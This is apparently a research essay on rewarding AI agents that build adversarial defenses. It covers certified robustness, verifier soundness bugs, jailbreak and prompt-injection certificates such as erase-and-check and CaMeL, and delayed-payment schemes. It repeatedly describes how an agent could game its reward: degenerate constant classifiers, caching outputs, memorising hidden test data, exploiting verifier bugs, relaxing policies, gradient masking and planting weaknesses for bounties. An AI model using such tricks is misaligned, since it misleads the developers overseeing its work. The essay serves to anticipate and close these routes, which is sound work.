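Under randomized smoothing, a classifier that gives every picture the same label always gets a unanimous vote. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies, its certified radius is the maximum, about 0.95, on every picture. A reward based on the average radius would therefore be higher for this classifier than for any useful one. Its certified accuracy at a radius chosen in advance is only 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. The developer has to choose that radius, since an agent could otherwise pick one so small that almost any classifier passes.

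The confidence calculation assumes independent draws. A submitted program that stored its first answer and returned it for every later draw would also get a unanimous vote. The evaluator can prevent this by accepting only weights, or by restarting the program for each draw.

A certificate also applies only to the picture it was computed for. If the agent can find the test pictures and their labels, it can train a network to recognize them under noise and earn valid certificates for them. The test pictures must therefore stay hidden from the agent, even though the attacks no longer need to be.

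*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) shows how narrow the threat model behind a certificate can be. Its attack makes large, smooth changes to a picture, mostly lightening or darkening parts of it. People hardly notice these changes, even though they fall far outside the certified radius. The changes move the picture deep into the region of a wrong class, so the defense mislabels the picture and certifies that label.

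| Dataset and noise level | Average radius, ordinary pictures | Average radius, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

The certificates are true, because no small change to the attacked picture alters its (wrong) label, and they don't inflate certified accuracy on a clean test set. They become dangerous at deployment if someone treats a large radius as a sign that the picture is genuine or the label correct. Certificates can also help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses them to decide how much to change a picture, which reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

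### When the proof is wrong

The inequality at the start of this section assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. An agent that tries hundreds of designs and keeps the highest score will also keep any design that triggers a bug in the verifier.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested verifiers on 26 small networks with 206 planted adversarial examples. The networks were trained so that strong attacks, including AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, would miss these examples. Three well-known verifiers wrongly certified some of the inputs with planted examples as safe. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, failed because they shared a software library written on the assumption that the window of a pooling layer, which averages neighboring values, always moves by its own width. On one network that broke this assumption, each of the two verifiers, in one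 of its two modes, certified all nine inputs with planted examples.

The library's developers have fixed the bug, but it shows how such a bug could mislead an honest agent. An agent that happened to change the spacing of a pooling layer would have seen its certified accuracy jump, with no reason to suspect the verifier.

Rounding errors are harder to eliminate. Proofs usually apply to exact arithmetic, but real hardware rounds after every operation. A computer that keeps three digits calculates (1,000 + 1) − 1,000 as 0, but (1,000 − 1,000) + 1 as 1. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for images that a verifier only just certified, then searched near them for adversarial examples. They found examples that contradicted the verifier in 82 of 320 cases, using five ways of running the same networks.

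They also considered an attacker who supplies the network, as an agent submitting a defense does. The verifier in this test had resisted their first method, but it wrongly certified a network they built. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave normally on one computer and misclassify almost everything on another. Every verifier they tested missed the bad behavior in at least some of these networks.

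These networks were built deliberately, and an agent is less likely to stumble on one than on a software bug. But a long search against a verifier with rounding errors could find small gains near the boundary. Szász and colleagues expect a proof to cover the deployed network only if it accounts for the exact order and precision of the calculations. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network to coarse values, so that rounding errors can't accumulate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies the same problem for another type of certificate.

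A developer can take some precautions, though they won't solve the problem completely. The developer can test the verifier on planted examples before using it as a reward. The international competition for verifiers has adopted this idea, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that any proof of safety on these tests probably indicates a bug. The developer can also attack the certified pictures on the hardware that will run the model. A single successful attack disproves the certificate, so the evaluator can reject the submission and repair the verifier.

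The agent should not write the verifier, because weakening the verifier would be an easier way to raise the score than strengthening the network. An agent may still propose a new kind of certificate, but then someone has to check the mathematics. For example, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 8.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. Cohen and colleagues' procedure would need about 10¹⁶ noisy copies per picture to certify that radius. The result must therefore rest on a different argument, which an evaluator would have to verify before rewarding it.

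### The price of a proof

Certified accuracy is much lower than robust accuracy measured with attacks. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels, the best network on RobustBench had 73.7% robust accuracy. In a comparison of certified methods in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), SortNet had the highest certified accuracy at the same limit, 40.4%.

| Dataset and largest change | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack | Method |
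|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels per value | 65.1% | 79.2% | Adversarial distillation |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per value | 40.4% | 54.8% | SortNet |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet, radius 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet, radius 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% | LipNeXt |
| ImageNet, radius 1 | 37% | 57% | Randomized smoothing, 2019 |

Some of the 33-point difference at 8 levels may be due to attacks that nobody has found, but years of attacks on adversarially trained networks suggest that most of it is real robustness that nobody can prove. An agent rewarded for certified accuracy would therefore probably choose a less robust network because its robustness is easier to prove. It would also give up a lot of ordinary accuracy, since SortNet mislabels 45% of unaltered pictures.

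The ImageNet figures are even less impressive than they look, because an ℓ₂ radius of 1 is small. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a picture, it allows a change of less than one level per value. The best ImageNet networks on RobustBench keep roughly 60% accuracy when an attacker may change every value by up to 4 levels, which can produce a change with an ℓ₂ length of about 6.

Certificates have become practical for large networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) limits how fast a network's output can change. If the top class leads by a margin *m*, and changing the input by a distance *d* moves that margin by at most *Kd*, then the label cannot change within a radius of *m*/*K*. It is difficult to keep *K* small without badly weakening the network. *LipNeXt* uses layers that preserve distances exactly, which made it possible to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters.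 Certified accuracy kept rising as the layers were made wider. Unlike randomized smoothing, this method needs no sampling and gives a deterministic guarantee.

Randomized smoothing takes more computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture on one graphics card. At that speed, certifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures would take 42 hours per submission, but 1,000 pictures with a tenth of the noisy copies would take about 25 minutes. The generative models that improve smoothing add more computation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that these models still lead on ImageNet but take 9 to 12 times as long as its own method.

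A developer who can't accept the loss in accuracy could require a minimum level of certified robustness and reward something else once a defense meets it. That would rule out defenses with no provable robustness, but gradient masking could again raise any part of the score that depends on attacks.

### Certificates for language models

An attacker can completely rewrite a prompt without changing its meaning, so text has no obvious equivalent of a small change to an image. Existing certificates apply only to attacks that add or replace a limited amount of text.

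*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) introduced a method called erase-and-check. It assumes that the attacker adds up to *d* tokens to the end of a harmful prompt to get it past a safety filter. The defense deletes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to *d*, and runs the filter on every version. One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags that prompt when there is no attack, it will also flag it here, whatever tokens the attacker added.

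With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, this guarantee covered more than 90% of the harmful test prompts. The defense also let through more than 90% of the harmless ones. The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. For a prompt of 40 tokens, of which up to 20 may come from the attacker, it is:

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
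| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 600 billion |

Every check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts and 611 checks would reject nearly all of them. The real errors are correlated, so fewer harmless prompts are rejected, but a utility gate is still essential.

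An agent rewarded with this certificate can still overfit to the test prompts, though the guarantee prevents overfitting to the added tokens. The certified detection rate equals the filter's ordinary detection rate on harmful prompts without an attack, so a filter that memorized the 500 harmful prompts in a test would get a perfect certified score even if it recognized no others.

Some later guarantees hold only under assumptions about the attacks. SmoothLLM, introduced by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack stops working once enough of its characters change. An attacker can look for an attack that violates this assumption, so the guarantee is unsuitable as a reward.

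*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for randomized text defenses without that assumption. One of these defenses was provably safe against suffixes averaging 6.41 tokens. The well-known gradient-based jailbreak suffixes are typically about 20 tokens long, and a role-play prompt can be hundreds of tokens long.

### Limiting what untrusted text can do

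*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which allows the attacker to write any text but limits what that text can cause an assistant to do.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in meeting notes and send him a report. One language model receives only this request and turns it into a short program to read the notes, extract the address and send the report. A second model reads the notes and extracts the address but can't use any tools. A conventional program carries out the steps and records where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks a security policy, which might forbid sending a confidential report to an address that came from an untrusted document.

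An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, but it can supply a false address, and then only the policy prevents the report from going to the attacker. CaMeL also doesn't prevent a hidden instruction from distorting a summary the user asked for. Its guarantee covers which actions the assistant takes and where data may go, as long as the policy and the code that enforces it are correct.

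CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and used almost three times as many tokens. Wang and colleagues' tests showed that the loss can be much greater when the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in a document.

This design suggests a different way to reward an agent. The developer could supply the program that enforces the policy, fix the policy in advance, and reward the agent for the tasks its assistant completes. Security would then be a requirement for every submission. The agent would gain nothing by making attacks look weaker, because its score would no longer depend on how well attacks perform. The developer would have to prevent the agent from editing the policy, because relaxing it would be an easy way to complete more tasks.

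### Do certificates cover the attacks that matter?

Critics object that real attackers rarely stay within the limits that make a proof possible. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that few attackers need to keep their changes too small to notice. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or take a new photograph. The injections that broke defenses in 2025 included plausible company policies many sentences long, far longer than an erase-and-check certificate could cover.

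Defenders of certificates can reply that a certificate's limits are at least explicit. A developer who reads "no change of length 0.32" knows that the guarantee doesn't cover cropping and can test for that separately, whereas nobody knows in advance which attacks are missing from a fixed suite. A classifier that fails on tiny changes can also hardly be called robust against larger ones, so the small guarantee may be a reasonable first requirement.

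The reply is convincing for assistants that handle untrusted documents, because a developer can state exactly which actions are off limits and enforce this for any text. For image classifiers, it justifies using certified accuracy as part of a reward, alongside attacks that make larger changes. Jailbreaks are the hardest case. Nobody has formally defined a harmful answer or all the ways to ask for one, so a verifier has nothing precise to prove. A developer who wants to reward resistance to jailbreaks still has to rely on attacks.

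## Delayed payment and penalties for defenses that break later

A defense that earns a reward by withstanding current attacks may fail against a stronger one developed later. Defense-GAN, for example, partly withstood the best attack known in 2018 but not a later one. A developer can therefore wait while others attack the defense and reward the agent only if it holds. A stricter developer also penalizes the agent if the defense breaks.

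### A prize for 90 days unbroken

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with this payment rule. The classifier must label each picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers get its code and weights and may submit any picture. The defense is broken if the classifier labels even one picture "bicycle" when human judges unanimously agree that it shows a bird. Entrants must also classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, because a classifier that always abstained would never make such a mistake.

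The organizers would "stake" the most promising defenses by offering a small prize for breaking each one. The first staked defense to last 90 days would win half the prize pool, and the other half would fund the attackers' prizes. A team could also stake its defense with its own money, which would go to whoever broke the defense or back to the team if nobody did.

A warm-up with three fixed attacks preceded the contest, and Brown and colleagues wrote a bad defense to show why the warm-up could not establish that a defense is robust. Their defense adds a little noise to the picture and rounds the output probabilities to 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary, which defeats an attack that follows it. The rounding hides the small changes in probability that a second attack uses to estimate the gradient. These few lines of code completely stopped both attacks but did not help against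 the third, which tries rotations and shifts by brute force.

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) said the full contest would open once someone had conclusively beaten the fixed attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato entered a classifier that scored 100% under all of them. As of November 2025, the contest's code page, Google's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, still said the organizers were verifying this entry and preparing to launch, so apparently no one has ever been paid under the 90-day rule.

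### The break-even condition

Let *V* be the payment and *L* the penalty if the defense breaks. Attackers break a degenerate defense before payment with probability *q*, and an honest defense survives with probability *s*. Building them costs *c*_d and *c*_h. The degenerate defense earns less on average than the honest one if

$$(1-q)V-qL-c_d \;<\; sV-(1-s)L-c_h$$

which rearranges to

$$q \;>\; (1-s)+\frac{c_h-c_d}{V+L}$$

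In an example with invented numbers, a builder is paid 100 if its defense survives. An honest defense costs 40 and survives with probability *s* = 0.7, while a degenerate one costs 5 and breaks with probability *q*. Without a penalty, the honest defense has the higher expected gain only if *q* exceeds 65%. A penalty of 50 for defenses that break lowers this threshold to about 53%, but it also reduces the honest builder's expected gain from 30 to 15. Nobody appears to have measured *q* or *s* for defenses built by research agents.

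The threshold depends on the sum of *V* and *L*, so raising the payment by 50 moves it as far as a penalty of 50 does. No penalty can bring the threshold below 1 − *s*, which is 30% here. If attackers break masked defenses less often than honest ones, waiting favors masking whatever the penalty.

A penalty matters more when the agent can submit many defenses. Eight degenerate defenses cost as much as one honest defense. If each can earn the full payment, the eight together earn more than the honest one unless *q* exceeds 91%. A penalty lowers that threshold to 62%.

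### What a penalty does to honest builders

An honest attempt is worth making only if the defense's chance of surviving exceeds (*c*_h + *L*)/(*V* + *L*). In the example, this threshold is 40% without a penalty and 60% with one. A builder facing a hard problem with even odds would expect to gain 10 without the penalty and lose 15 with it, so under the penalty it would have good reason to work on something easier. Raising the payment to 150 and keeping the penalty lowers the threshold to 45%, but the developer pays more.

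Reward points cost no money, but a penalty works differently when the builder is an agent in training, because common training algorithms compare attempts with each other. Adding the same number to every outcome therefore doesn't change what the agent learns. A payment of 100 with a penalty of 50 is the same as a payment of 150 with no penalty, shifted down by 50. The penalty has a separate effect only if the agent may decline to submit and receive zero. Once it has finished a defense, the agent should then submit it if it thinks the chance of survival is above *L*/(*V* + *L*), where *V* is the payment and *L* is the penalty. In this example, that is one third. Without a penalty, it should submit any defense, however weak. A penalty can therefore make it worthwhile for an agent to admit that it found nothing good, which is probably the best use of a penalty in training. This result is also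 derived and has not been tested.

The closest test with AI systems comes from software security. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the US defense research agency DARPA, seven autonomous systems looked for bugs in real software and wrote patches. The organizers scored patches only after the deadline, and a patch had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organizers had produced for that bug. Trail of Bits, a finalist, noted in its blog post *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that this rewards fixing the root cause over filtering one particular input.

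The contest also multiplied a system's total on each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. This penalty is mild. A system with ten accurate submissions worth six points each would start with 60 points and lose less than 0.01 points for one wrong patch, or 3.75 points for ten wrong patches.

The teams nevertheless responded to the penalty. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code of all seven systems. Three of them sometimes wrote patches for suspected bugs without a crashing input to test against. All three limited the number of these patches and held them back, although late patches earned as little as half the points. One waited at least 45 minutes and checked its own success rate first, and another waited until half an hour before the deadline. The penalty also moved one team from second place to third. But no contest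 was run without the penalty for comparison, so nobody knows how many bad or good patches it prevented.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often simple patching agents pass a fixed set of tests without properly fixing the bug. Two agents, working outside the contest, produced 53 and 57 patches that passed every automatic check. Experts found that 38% and 46% of these, respectively, were wrong. Some of the wrong patches suppressed the crash but left its cause in place, and a new crashing input could expose them. Others subtly changed what the program does. Waiting for attacks would not reveal those changes, so delayed payment still needs a utility gate.

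### Paying for breaks

The value of *q* depends on how many people attack and how hard they try, and a bounty can raise it. Unfortunately it lowers *s* as well. Suppose each attacker has an independent 20% chance of breaking a degenerate defense and a 7% chance of breaking an honest one. With the payment and costs from before, the expected gains are:

| Attackers | Degenerate, no penalty | Honest, no penalty | Degenerate, penalty 50 | Honest, penalty 50 |
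|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 40 | 22 | 31 |
| 5 | 28 | 30 | −6 | 14 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | −39 | −17 |
| 20 | −4 | −17 | −53 | −55 |

With three attackers, the penalty makes honest work pay better. With ten, it drives honest builders away, and with twenty nobody should build anything. The all-or-nothing rule causes this problem. If one misclassified image counted as a break, every network on the RobustBench leaderboard would fail immediately, since even the best ones misclassify about a quarter of attacked images. A developer could instead have the builder state a robust accuracy in advance, and count the defense as broken only if an attack pushes accuracy well below that figure.

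WhibOx, a contest in hiding secret keys inside published programs, has several times rewarded programs for the time they stay unbroken. According to WhibOx's *Competition Rules*, a program that is still unbroken after *n* days earns *n* more points. WhibOx (2019) gave an attacker who extracted the key as many points as the program had at that moment, so attackers earned the most for breaking the programs that had lasted longest. According to slides from the conference Real World Crypto, attackers broke all 94 programs in the 2017 edition, 86% of them within a day.

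The best program that year won even though it lasted only 28 days, because the contest ranks designers by the highest score they ever reached. A defense that masks its gradients would also do well under this rule if attackers took a month to get past the masking. A developer who wants robustness has to pay at the end of the period, as Brown and colleagues proposed.

WhibOx (2024) offered designers and attackers equal prizes, kept attacks open for more than three weeks after the last submission, and banned teams from breaking their own programs. That ban removes an obvious way to cheat. With a bounty of *B*, a builder and an attacker who work together can plant a weakness, report it and collect *B* − *L* − *c*_d between them. They profit whenever the bounty exceeds the penalty *L* plus *c*_d, the small cost of a bad defense. Self-staking in Brown and colleagues' proposal removes the profit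 because the builder's penalty is the bounty. The same precaution makes sense when one company's model both builds and attacks defenses.

Some recent schemes pay more for finding errors than for work that holds up when checked. In *ERROR*, a University of Bern project running from 2024 to 2028, specialists check published psychology papers. As its founder explained in an article quoted in Slashdot's *pay researchers to spot errors in published papers*, authors receive 250 Swiss francs for cooperating and another 250 if the checkers find at most minor errors. A checker can earn up to 2,500 francs. Authors face no financial penalty, which presumably makes them more willing to take part.

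Games with AI targets instead charge the attackers. *0xfreysa/agent* (Willison, 2024) describes one in which 195 people sent 482 paid messages to a language model that guarded a prize pool. The price rose to $444.36 per message, and the prize was about $45,000. Money evidently attracts attackers, but a fee limits how often they try. Someone with a 1% chance per attempt of winning 50 should stop when an attempt costs more than 0.50. In HackQuest's *InjectMe* (2026), a successful attacker takes the defender's pool, and otherwise the defender keeps it. Nethermind's *Teeception* also pays defenders out of the fees for failed attempts, though in January 2025 Nethermind described it as not yet functional. Both hide the defender's prompt, so a defense could survive because it is secret rather than robust.

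In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams earned no points directly for breaking a rival's patch. But Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a new crashing input could defeat other teams' patches and lower their accuracy. Extra inputs for a known bug did not lower the submitting team's own accuracy. However, only the last input submitted earned points, and inputs were worth less the later they were submitted, so a team that submitted another gave up some of its own points for the chance to hurt its rivals.

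Large penalties also make it important who decides that a defense is broken. A bug report on CodeHawks (2026), a site for security reviews, examines a scheme in which people stake money on a program's security. It argues that a fabricated finding of a breach could cost honest stakers their whole stake before they could withdraw it. Attackers of image defenses have also produced false findings by honest mistake, such as when they changed images ten times as much as allowed. In the example with a penalty, if false findings struck 5% of the honest defenses that would otherwise survive, the honest builder's gain would fall from 15 to about 10.

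### Training an agent on late rewards

A verdict that arrives after 90 days can't guide an agent during a project. The agent still needs a quick score for its hill-climbing, and if that score comes from a fixed attack suite, the agent can exploit it as before. If the agent's weights never change, a later penalty has no effect on it, except perhaps through a warning in its instructions. Whether such a warning would help is untested.

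Training an agent on delayed verdicts can change its habits, but slowly. A developer who updates the agent every day will have changed it 90 times before the first verdict arrives. That verdict applies to choices made by an earlier version, and correcting for the difference between versions adds noise.

Each verdict also provides little information, because it is only "broken" or "unbroken". Distinguishing a 70% survival rate from a 35% one at two standard errors takes about 14 projects of each kind, and distinguishing 72% from 70% takes about 4,100 of each. The verdict doesn't show which of an agent's hundreds of choices mattered. If the agent adds a useless masking step to an adversarially trained network and the network survives, training reinforces the masking step too. A break is more informative, because the attack often reveals which component failed, and a developer could penalize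 the choices behind that component.

Many defenses are also likely to break at once. BPDA worked against a whole family of defenses, so a thousand agent-built defenses that rely on the same trick may all survive until someone finds an attack that defeats it, and then all fail. If the developer gives the rewards before then, it will already have trained the agent a thousand times to use the trick. Automated attackers can run months of attacks in hours, but they may not find the attack that a human would have thought of by the end of the waiting period.

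Paying part of the reward at once can speed up learning, but it can also make masking at least as profitable as honest work. Suppose the developer pays 50 on submission and 50 after survival, with no penalty. Because the first half is certain, the honest builder expects to gain 50 + 0.7 × 50 − 40 = 45. The degenerate builder expects to gain 95 − 50*q*, which is at least 45 even if attackers break every masked defense. If the developer takes back the first 50 after a break, the threshold returns to the original 65%. No published training run appears to have paid an agent for survival in either way.
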